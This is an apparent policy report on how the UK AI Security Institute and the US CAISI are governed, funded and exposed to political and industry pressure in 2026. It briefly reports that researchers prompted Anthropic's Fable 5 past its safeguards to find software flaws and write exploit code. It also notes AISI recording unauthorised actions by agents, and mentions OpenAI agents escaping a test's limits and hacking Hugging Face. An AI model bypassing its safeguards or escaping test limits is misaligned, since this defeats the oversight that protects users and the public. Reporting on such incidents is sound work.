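In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but dropped him after four days. On 23 April it named Chris Fall instead, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an unnamed Commerce official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By that account, Burns was still completing the paperwork for the job and never took up the post.

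Transformer reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The department has not publicly confirmed this. Whichever account is right, Burns may have lost the job because of his previous employer, and most people qualified to run CAISI have worked for one of the companies it tests.

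Fall resigned three months later, and the department confirmed his departure on 20 July. Rozen reported for Reuters that the department gave no reason and that a Trump spokesperson declined to comment. A Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (Axios' *Scoop*), though the April announcement gave no indication of this and called Fall the "next Director". Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had ousted both men, but the public evidence on Fall shows only that he resigned, not why.

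Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The department promised a permanent successor within weeks, but there was still none in November. Raman is a former dean of engineering, so CAISI had a scientifically qualified leader. But he also has to run all of NIST, and an acting director is in a weak position to argue with the White House.

### The move towards the White House

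On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an unnamed White House official, who explained that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. CNN had put the unit's staff at roughly 30, so the move would affect about a tenth of them.

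The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics worried that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the unit more attention and money, which it needed.

AISI's leaders are also close to the head of government, but that arrangement is public. An informal reporting line makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. When Budd and Khanna complained about CAISI's publications, each could reasonably think he had written to whoever was in charge. Budd addressed his complaint to Cairncross and Kratsios and copied Lutnick, while Khanna addressed his to Lutnick.

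### How AISI got its director

AISI also went a long time without a permanent director. Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, served as interim director for almost a year, until August 2026. But the government went about replacing him differently.

In June 2026 DSIT advertised the job publicly at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 and promised selection on merit through open competition. Shortlisted candidates faced an informal interview, a take-home task and a session with AISI's staff before the final panel. The advertisement asked for someone who could hold "difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it". The department still made the appointment, and candidates who wanted to discuss the job contacted DSIT's director general for emerging technology and AI rather than an AISI board.

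The new director would handle policy, national security and operations, and would share the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who leads on science. This gives the scientific side some protection, because installing a loyal director would not give a minister control of the research. The advertisement also set a minimum term of three years, but only as an expectation that bound neither side.

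UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported in August that Henry de Zoete had got the job. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, had helped to set up the institute. Public announcements do not make clear whether he came through the advertised competition. He had advised a Conservative prime minister and took up the post under a Labour one, which suggests that party loyalty did not decide his appointment.

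### Whether distance from Commerce would have helped

The table separates what is publicly established about CAISI in 2026 from what unnamed sources have said about who was responsible.

| Event | Established publicly | Account from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the 5 May notice | The page had disappeared by 11 May | The White House asked for it (Gold) |
| Halt to reports on models | No order is public, and a report on Kimi K3 appeared in July | Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction (Gizmodo) |
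| Replacement of Burns | Commerce named Fall as director | The White House intervened (Transformer) |
| Fall's departure | Commerce confirmed that he resigned | The post was always temporary (Axios) |
| Reporting to the White House | NIST's director is CAISI's acting head | Officials were asked to report there informally (ABC News) |

If these accounts are correct, taking CAISI out of the Commerce Department would not by itself have kept its reports public, because the White House can put pressure on almost any executive branch agency, even one with its own building and budget. A draft House bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. That would bring it closer to the secretary and leave it just as exposed to White House pressure.

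Commerce may have given the unit some protection. Its officials argued for civilian testing when others wanted to hand the work to intelligence agencies, and a small independent agency would have had no Cabinet secretary to make that argument. But the department was not a reliable defender. According to Reuters' summary of The Information's story, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI around April. If so, Commerce had brought the White House into the unit's management before the announcement disappeared.

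Embedding made that possible because CAISI had no board that could refuse the invitation, and its director could not cite a legal duty to publish. Its reports appeared on NIST's website, so officials could remove one without persuading anyone at CAISI that it was wrong. The White House could still have put pressure on a separate body with a statutory duty to publish, but it would have had to ask the body's leaders to break the law or get Congress to change it.

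Britain's experience shows that placing a unit inside a department does not always lead to such orders. AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI and now belongs to the ministry closest to the Prime Minister, yet there is no public report of ministers telling it to stop publishing. American officials had a stronger motive to interfere, because several agencies wanted control of the testing. AISI's most prominent warning, the November letter, also supported a policy that the Prime Minister wanted to announce. There is no public example yet of AISI trying to publish a finding that its ministers wanted to keep quiet.

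## Conflicts with the department's other aims and with the companies tested

A host department can bias a testing unit without giving it orders, because the department wants other things from the companies whose models the unit tests. The department may want these companies to build data centres, sell it software on good terms or obey its export rules.

Suppose a ministry is about to buy a company's chatbot when the ministry's testers find that its safeguards are easy to break. The official responsible for both the purchase and the testing can ask the testers to repeat the experiment, give the company another month to respond, or publish after the contract is signed. Each request is reasonable on its own. The testers may also choose milder words without being asked, because they know the same official approves their purchases and new posts. This can delay or soften the findings without anyone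 breaking a rule, and an MP or journalist would find no instruction to change the result.

This pressure can also work against the company, because a ministry that has just restricted a model has a reason to prefer findings that justify the restriction.

### Britain's agreements with the companies AISI tests

In 2025 DSIT signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind while AISI, then part of DSIT, was testing their models. Each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that neither side can enforce in court.

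Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the earliest memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February. The next day, DSIT published it and announced AISI's change of name. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. The longest and most detailed is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which dates from December and lasts 36 months.

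| Company | Public services and economic growth | Work with AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI tools to help people use government services online; support for startups, science and supply chains | Continued joint research on abilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | Use of its models across government and business, including in justice, defence and education; possible part in AI Growth Zones | Possible new programme for sharing technical information; possible joint safety research |
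| Google DeepMind | A "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum; help with automated laboratories | Priority technical access to frontier models; joint research on safety and security |

All three agreements state that they do not affect future purchasing decisions. The Google agreement adds that it gives Google no advantage or disadvantage in any competition for contracts, and that neither side intends to create an "organisational conflict of interest" in future procurement. These terms are a sensible way to protect Google's competitors, but none of the agreements has a similar term to protect AISI's findings from DSIT's interest in the rest of the deal.

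DSIT was also a customer of AI companies. Anthropic announced that the department had chosen it to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, which would start with advice on finding work. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* reported that civil servants already used a tool for summarising documents that ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, another tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the public's responses to government consultations, which takes officials weeks. A serious flaw in one of these models would have been a problem for DSIT's own services, so the department had a practical reason to want honest tests, but also a reason to fear embarrassing results.

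Ministers presented the agreements as good economic news. In its press release on the Google agreement, DSIT (2025) added that a technology pact with the United States had helped to secure more than £24 billion of private investment in November alone. The pact, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, lists the partnership between AISI and CAISI alongside the promotion of both countries' AI exports.

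AISI probably benefited from being part of a larger deal, because a ministry can offer Google goodwill and a route into public services in return for priority access, while a testing team on its own has little to offer. But the larger deal also meant that a report that angered Google could have put more than AISI's access at risk, and DSIT's officials would have known this when they read a draft.

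Joint research ties AISI more closely to the companies it tests. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans to share models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish reports together. One subject of the research is how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company's scientists know its models best, so AISI would learn less without them. But co-authors normally have to agree on the text, and AISI may later have to judge a company by a monitoring method that the company's own staff helped develop.

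Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to such ties on the day DSIT published the Anthropic agreement, though she was responding mainly to AISI's new work with the defence ministry's laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) warned that superficial tests might clear AI systems for military use before they were ready, and argued that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". AISI would find it hard to insulate itself completely while testing is voluntary, because it needs the companies' help to examine unreleased models. Her argument is stronger against the department's commercial agreements, which AISI doesn't need for its tests.

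The July 2026 reorganisation only partly separated promoting AI from testing it. AISI moved to a different department from the officials who deal with industry, but one minister still served in both. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, addresses him as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

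### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department both promotes American technology and controls its export. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, answers to the same secretary as CAISI. In June 2026 the secretary, Lutnick, used the export powers against a company whose cooperation CAISI depended on.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cyber work. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

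On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

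Commerce had used such letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but this letter was much broader. According to Mayer Brown, the letter would be the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it counted remote use of the model as an export. Three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers.

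Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

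The government had not published its reasons, which encouraged people to look for political ones. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) traces that dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon and Commerce are separate departments, and the Amazon report gave Commerce a separate reason to act. Even so, because of the dispute, people could suspect a political motive behind any finding CAISI made about Anthropic.

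Commerce relaxed the controls on 26 June, letting selected organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised in return to work with the government on standards and releases. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. In a letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

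CAISI's part in the lifting of the controls shows how difficult its position had become. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". By then Anthropic wanted to sell its model again, and Commerce, CAISI's own department, needed grounds for lifting the controls, so a favourable result suited both. The result may well have been correct, but the public learned of it from a sentence in Anthropic's announcement, without CAISI's data or methods. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports at the time.

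The episode could also lead developers to show CAISI less, since a flaw they reveal might prompt another part of Commerce to block their sales. So far there is little sign of this. The report that prompted the order came from Amazon, and Anthropic responded by offering the government more: earlier access to models and safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

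These offers still have drawbacks for CAISI. A small unit can test more with Anthropic's computing power and engineers, but it then relies on the company for a larger part of the test. Anthropic also made its commitments while Commerce was deciding whether it could sell its best models, so it was less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. A company in that position may cooperate closely with the testers while being careful about what it tells them without being asked.

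### Industry ministries in Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia put their units in ministries whose main job is to help industry grow. Both ministries already led on AI policy, so they were the easiest place to start a new team, which probably made them the obvious choice.

Canada's 2024 budget pledged C$2.4 billion for AI, of which C$50 million, about 2%, was for a safety institute. The government placed the safety institute in the industry ministry, although an article published before the launch had argued against putting it inside a single department if it was to do more than pass on findings. The article, *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, was concerned more with authority and reach than with bias. Canadian departments hold large amounts of data that they find hard to share, and a unit belonging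 to one of them might struggle to influence the rest. The article proposed partnerships across government and possibly a power to make companies hand over their models.

Australia's National AI Plan covers both the benefits of AI and the safety of Australians, and the industry department carries out much of it. On 1 April 2026 Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and for science, signed a memorandum with Anthropic (Australian Government, 2026). It covers technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute as well as data centres, energy supply, startups and the use of AI by public servants. Eight weeks later, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established". The minister had therefore agreed how the institute would work with a company before it had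 a complete team to consult.

The Australian memorandum has a better conflict clause than the British ones because it rules out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions as well as in purchasing. A regulator could cite that clause if Anthropic asked for a favour. The clause would be less useful to a tester whose manager wanted a less critical report, because a test result is not a regulatory decision.

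### What the companies contribute

Because testing is voluntary, a company can punish a unit for an unwelcome finding by delaying access to its next model or sending fewer engineers to help. It can also build goodwill by giving the government things it wants. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project, AISI's programme of outside research on keeping AI systems under control, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Australia's AI Safety Institute and non-profit organisations, including the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, also support it, so the project does not rely on AI companies alone.

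A much larger contribution came in October 2026, after AISI had moved to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that would use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government would provide £100 million, and OpenAI would give £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic would give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Together, the companies would supply up to two-thirds of the advertised £300 million.

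The Cabinet Office described the laboratory as an "independent, non-profit organisation", with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. Neither AISI nor the two companies would run it. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office did not name a director or board, explain who would appoint them, or say whether OpenAI or Anthropic could have a seat on the committee.

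EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) points out that none of the companies' £200 million is for AISI and none of it is cash. Credits are valued at what a customer would pay, so they probably cost a developer less than that to provide. They also give the laboratory a reason to build its methods around the donors' models, which would make switching expensive.

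AISI faces an indirect conflict. It tests whether these companies' models could help someone make a biological weapon. If it found that a new model was dangerous, its host department would have to consider restricting or publicly criticising a product that the department's new laboratory relied on. The laboratory's scientists might welcome such a warning more readily than the officials who had negotiated the £200 million.

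### Staff who come from the companies and go back

Staff whom AISI and CAISI recruit from the companies they test know how a developer builds its safeguards and where to look for weaknesses. They may also have friends at their former company or hope to return to it. The risk of favouritism is clearest when someone is about to leave. A researcher on a two-year contract who wants a job at a laboratory has a personal reason not to embarrass it.

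Some people do move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Neither move is evidence that the person favoured a company while in office. Banning such moves would probably also deter some people from joining AISI, because they want to be able to return to industry.

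A unit can keep staff who recently worked for a company away from tests of that company's models, although in a team of 30 like CAISI this might remove the only person who understood the system. Excluding everyone with industry experience would be a crude alternative, as the Commerce Department's treatment of Collin Burns showed.

### The chair of ARIA

People who worry about these ties often propose a statutory body at a distance from ministers. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has that status, but it still faced a conflict of interest involving a company in September 2026. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, had also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser and had written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which DSIT's agreements with OpenAI and Google were meant to help deliver.

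The science minister, Chris McDonald, later told MPs that officials had learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic (McDonald, 2026). McDonald said they assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed in August with the interim permanent secretary that Clifford could stay. Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards to stop the company gaining from ARIA's information.

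Anthropic's appointment of Clifford became public on 2 September. He was to be managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan that combining a lobbying job with the chairmanship of a body that funds much AI-related research created "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Onwurah was not satisfied and said that "questions remain" (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

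McDonald let him stay until 6 November while BIST began looking for a successor. During those two months ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the restrictions. These terms were stricter than those set in August, which suggests officials had found the original terms harder to defend in public than in private.

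ARIA's legal separation did not prevent the conflict. A company can hire the head of a statutory body as easily as a civil servant, and part-time chairs are especially exposed to conflicts because they usually have other work. The decision also stayed in Whitehall, where the sponsoring department assessed the conflict and approved the arrangement. Parliament ended the arrangement within days of finding out. This was easier because Clifford held a prominent public post, whereas a senior AISI engineer's next job would attract much less attention.

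ARIA funds research and does not test Anthropic's models, so Clifford had no test findings to soften. A similar appointment at a statutory testing body would be more serious. The case is therefore a good reason for strict rules on outside jobs wherever the testing body is placed, but it does little to support placing it in a ministry.

### The case for keeping testers close

Some officials would accept these conflicts because they think having the testers inside the department leads to better decisions. A minister for AI has to weigh growth against safety wherever the testers work. If the testers moved out, the people who argue for investment would still see the minister every day, while the testers would have to ask for meetings like any other outside group. On this view, a department with mixed aims needs its scientists close by more than a department devoted to safety would.

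The export-control episode supports this argument. If Anthropic's comparison was right, a competent tester could have told Lutnick before 12 June that weaker, widely available models produced the same exploit code. He might still have acted, but he would have known that withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. CAISI was part of his department but had only a peripheral role in the decision, which suggests that placing a unit in a minister's department does not ensure that the minister consults it.

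The argument works better for private advice than for public findings. A minister can hear a blunt assessment and still promote investment without contradiction, provided that nobody edits the assessment to suit the investment. When the department also controls publication, however, its commercial interests can affect what the public reads.

The agreements, letters and company statements in these cases contain no example of AISI or CAISI changing a finding to please a company or a minister. Some of AISI's work is evidence against such influence. While its hosts were courting OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI found vulnerabilities in both companies' models, recorded unauthorised actions by their agents, and told the Prime Minister that current safety methods have significant limitations.

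AISI's unwelcome findings are only moderately reassuring. They show that it can criticise companies, but outsiders see only the final text and cannot know whether an earlier draft was harsher or whether a planned test was never run. The best available check is to compare a unit's results with those of outside testers who had the same access to the same model. Both the department and the company stood to gain from a good result on Fable 5's safeguards. Checking that result this way would need the tests behind CAISI's verdict, but Anthropic's announcement gives only the verdict.

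## Budgets, reorganisations and changes of government

A minister can decide whether a testing unit survives another year without interfering with its findings. AISI and CAISI are each funded through a larger budget, and no founding law protects either from closure. AISI has nonetheless grown under three prime ministers, while Congress has given CAISI little more than it did in the unit's first year.

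### How Parliament votes on AISI's money

MPs approve each department's spending as a few large totals. For 2026–27, DSIT asked for £15.2 billion of capital spending, which under government accounting rules includes research, and £918 million for day-to-day costs. In its memorandum explaining the request, DSIT (2026) divided the money into five broad groups. AI is in "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", along with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. That group had £599 million, about ten times AISI's planned budget.

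A second breakdown in the memorandum lists capital spending by organisation. ARIA has its own line (£220 million), as does even the Information Commissioner's Office (£0.5 million). AISI has none, so its £60 million is presumably part of the £1.2 billion of "other costs". If ministers had halved AISI's budget and given the money to a neighbouring programme, the totals that Parliament approved would have stayed the same.

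According to the memorandum, DSIT ministers would decide during the year how to redeploy underspends. In its research budgets to 2029–30, DSIT (2025) also reserved the right to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected", and asked readers to treat its figures as a guide. Losing underspends is a particular risk for a unit that hires scarce specialists. If AISI budgets for 50 new researchers but has found only 30 by the autumn, another team can ask for the unspent money. The same flexibility can help AISI, because ministers can give it extra money within a year if a company unexpectedly offers a model that is expensive to test.

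ARIA's budget is easier for outsiders to follow, because anyone comparing two years' published figures would notice a cut to its grant. The budget was also due to grow much faster, from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30. Ministers set ARIA's grant too, so its legal status doesn't explain the growth.

### AISI's funding since 2023

| Announced | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Start-up money for the taskforce, with no fixed end date |
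| November 2023 | The 2024–25 level, repeated each year | Until the end of the decade, if AISI could show it still needed the money |
| October 2025 | £66 million | 2025–26 |
| June 2025 | £240 million, or £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| October 2026 | An additional £120 million | Not specified |

These amounts cannot simply be added together. The first £100 million also paid for taskforce work that AISI did not inherit. The £240 million was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's figure of £60 million a year, published four months later, refers to the same money.

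The £240 million was a small cut, although it sounded like a large increase. AISI's budget was due to fall by 9% after 2025–26, to £60 million a year for four years. DSIT described this as enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rose by 2% a year, the 2029–30 budget would buy 16% less than the 2025–26 one. Meanwhile, testing is probably getting more expensive, because models can now complete much longer tasks, and each attempt at a long task uses more computing power and staff time.

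The freeze lasted less than seven months. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes this as additional money but gives no period for spending it, although it gives a yearly figure for research on AI and jobs. If AISI spends the money over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. If it spends the money over all four years of the existing plan, its budget will average £90 million a year.

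Neither figure is guaranteed. The UK government's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to a spending review in 2027, when the Treasury could revise departments' later budgets. Britain must also hold a general election by August 2029, during the last year of AISI's plan.

### CAISI's funding

CAISI's first funding came from Congress's spending law for the 2024 fiscal year, which ended that September. The law let NIST spend up to $10 million of its research budget on CAISI. The Biden administration then asked for nearly $50 million more for NIST's AI work in 2025, much of it for CAISI. Congress never passed an ordinary spending law for that year and mostly continued the previous year's budgets.

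The Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's overall 2026 budget by $325 million. Congress rejected most of that cut, and the spending law of January 2026 again allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. CAISI may have received somewhat more. Transformer found in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies a CAISI budget of about $13 million to $15 million. NIST may have added money from elsewhere.

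CAISI's existence was also uncertain. In his first week back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and gave officials 180 days to review everything agencies had done under it. In March 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described the institute as "established on a temporary basis" and urged Congress to make it permanent by law. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, had tried with colleagues to establish and fund the institute through a spending bill in 2024. He promised in February 2025 to introduce legislation again, but CAISI still has no founding law.

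Brookings argued that the unit was useful to a president who wanted American companies to lead. Businesses are more willing to buy AI that a credible body has tested, and NIST had been ranking facial recognition software by accuracy since 2017 without holding that industry back. In June 2025 the administration renamed the unit and gave it new work, so it evidently accepted that testing was worth keeping. In the five months before the renaming, staff had no assurance that their unit would survive, and government-wide staff cuts reached NIST.

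### The end of DSIT

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, mostly from parts of the business department. The next government expanded it, moving the Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, from the Cabinet Office in July 2024. DSIT's statement of who is accountable for its spending (DSIT, 2026) lists four further changes announced in 2025. These included taking over responsibility for the government's own cyber security from the Cabinet Office and absorbing two executive agencies, Building Digital UK and the UK Space Agency.

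DSIT published its annual report on 14 July 2026 (DSIT, 2026). In it, the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, described "a more integrated department" and three values that would guide it "as the department matures". A week later, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the new Prime Minister was breaking up the department. The future of the Government Digital Service was still unclear. Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that members of the Lords put an urgent question on 22 July about funding and strategy for AI and science. The Cabinet Office published its fact sheet that afternoon.

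| Work | Host before July 2026 | New host |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Policy on digital identity | Cabinet Office | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
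| Screening of foreign investment for security risks | Cabinet Office | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve ministers most directly. The new AI Taskforce is part of this office. The fact sheet places AISI in the Cabinet Office but does not state whether it would join the taskforce in the new office.

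The government's general reason for ending DSIT was that "technology and innovation are not separate sectors of our economy", so officials working on them should be in the departments where they could do most for industry, culture and public services. This reasoning doesn't apply well to AISI, which doesn't promote any sector. The Cabinet Office justified moving both AISI and AI strategy as a way to deliver a "step change" in the civil service's use of AI. It gave no reason connected with testing or security, although its existing role in coordinating national security policy was a good one.

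Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that the receiving departments might "lack capacity" to give DSIT's subjects the attention they needed (Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026)). Three days later, on 6 August, she complained that the media had reported where DSIT's teams would go but that this "remains unconfirmed" by ministers (Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026)). The fact sheet had named AISI's destination but described many other subjects only in broad terms, so AISI's staff had more certainty than many of their colleagues.

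A British prime minister can make these changes without an act of Parliament. If a minister's legal powers, property or contracts have to pass to another minister, the government can transfer them by an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. Parliament can reject some of these orders but hardly ever does. AISI was one of the easier parts of DSIT to move because it has no legal powers that would need transferring. ARIA also got a new sponsoring department in July, but it kept its contracts and continued to employ its own staff.

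### What the move changed for AISI

Very little has been published about AISI's staff and systems since the move, and neither department appears to have announced how many people transferred, when their employment formally changed, or which computer network they now use. Civil servants who move with their work normally keep their existing pay and conditions at first, and there is no sign that AISI lost posts. AISI's website was still out of date in late November, which suggests that the practical side of the move was unfinished or a low priority.

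The budget is equally hard to trace. The £60 million for 2026–27 was in DSIT's plans, so the Cabinet Office should have received whatever AISI had not spent by the time it moved. Departments usually record such transfers in the revised budgets they send to Parliament around February. Until then, there may be no official figure for AISI's budget under the Cabinet Office. The £120 million announced in October is the clearest public evidence that the Treasury expects the unit to continue there.

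AISI also changed its director and lost its chief technology officer within ten weeks of the move, but it continued to publish. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the day after the fact sheet. Staff had presumably finished most of that work before they knew about the move, so AISI's autumn work is a better test of the move's effect. AISI still examined GPT-6 Astra in September, and its temporary loss of access to Mythos 5.1 was unrelated to the reorganisation.

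Parliamentary scrutiny became more complicated. Onwurah's committee had overseen DSIT, and the business committee oversees the department that inherited DSIT's work on science. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee is responsible for scrutinising the Cabinet Office. MPs on all three committees can now reasonably claim an interest in AISI, and ministers can more easily give each committee a partial answer.

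Two of the committees wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in September. On 4 September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, wrote on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, and enclosed a newspaper article he had written. He promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not commit to any of them.

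AISI's position at the centre did give MPs one better opportunity to question the government. At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Byrne asked the Prime Minister how Britain would protect itself from AI systems that advance faster than people can make them safe. Burnham replied by reading from the AISI directors' letter. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* and wrote that his committee's report of two weeks earlier had set out many of the principles the Prime Minister adopted. A DSIT minister could not have spoken for the whole government. But the Liaison Committee usually questions the Prime Minister only about three times a year, on many subjects, so it cannot replace a committee that examines AISI's budget and results.

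### What reorganisations cost

The government has not published a cost for breaking up DSIT, and the best estimates for earlier reorganisations are 16 years old. In *Reorganising Central Government* (2010), the National Audit Office surveyed public bodies about 51 reorganisations between 2005 and 2009 and put their total cost at £780 million, or about £15 million each on average. This figure does not subtract any savings, and it depends on estimates from organisations that often had not tracked their spending. Most of the money went on changes to arm's-length bodies, not on moves between ministries. The auditors also found that departments were bad at identifying the benefits they expected and checking whether they had achieved them.

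White and Dunleavy (2010) used case studies and interviews with officials to estimate that setting up a new department costs about £15 million in the first year, including IT, buildings and a new corporate centre. Their report, *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments*, was a joint project of the Institute for Government, a think tank, and the London School of Economics. The estimate matches the audit office's average only by coincidence, because the two figures cover different kinds of change. Each would be more than £20 million at today's prices.

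The researchers estimated that lost productivity could cost up to a further £34 million while staff adjusted to a new department. This is the least certain part of the estimate, because nobody measures a policy team's output and the researchers had to assume how much working time would be lost. The loss could still plausibly exceed the set-up cost, because thousands of people spend part of their time finding out who their manager is, rewriting plans and waiting for new accounts and passes. Reorganisation budgets don't include this lost time.

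Pay can add a permanent cost when people from two departments do the same job on different salaries, because the lower-paid group expects a rise and managers rarely cut the other group's pay. The estimated cost is the pay gap multiplied by the number of lower-paid staff. This applies less to AISI's technical staff, because their allowance can change to keep their total salary the same. The unit has up to 150 other staff. If each of them needed a £2,000 rise to match Cabinet Office colleagues, AISI would spend up to £300,000 more a year before pensions and tax.

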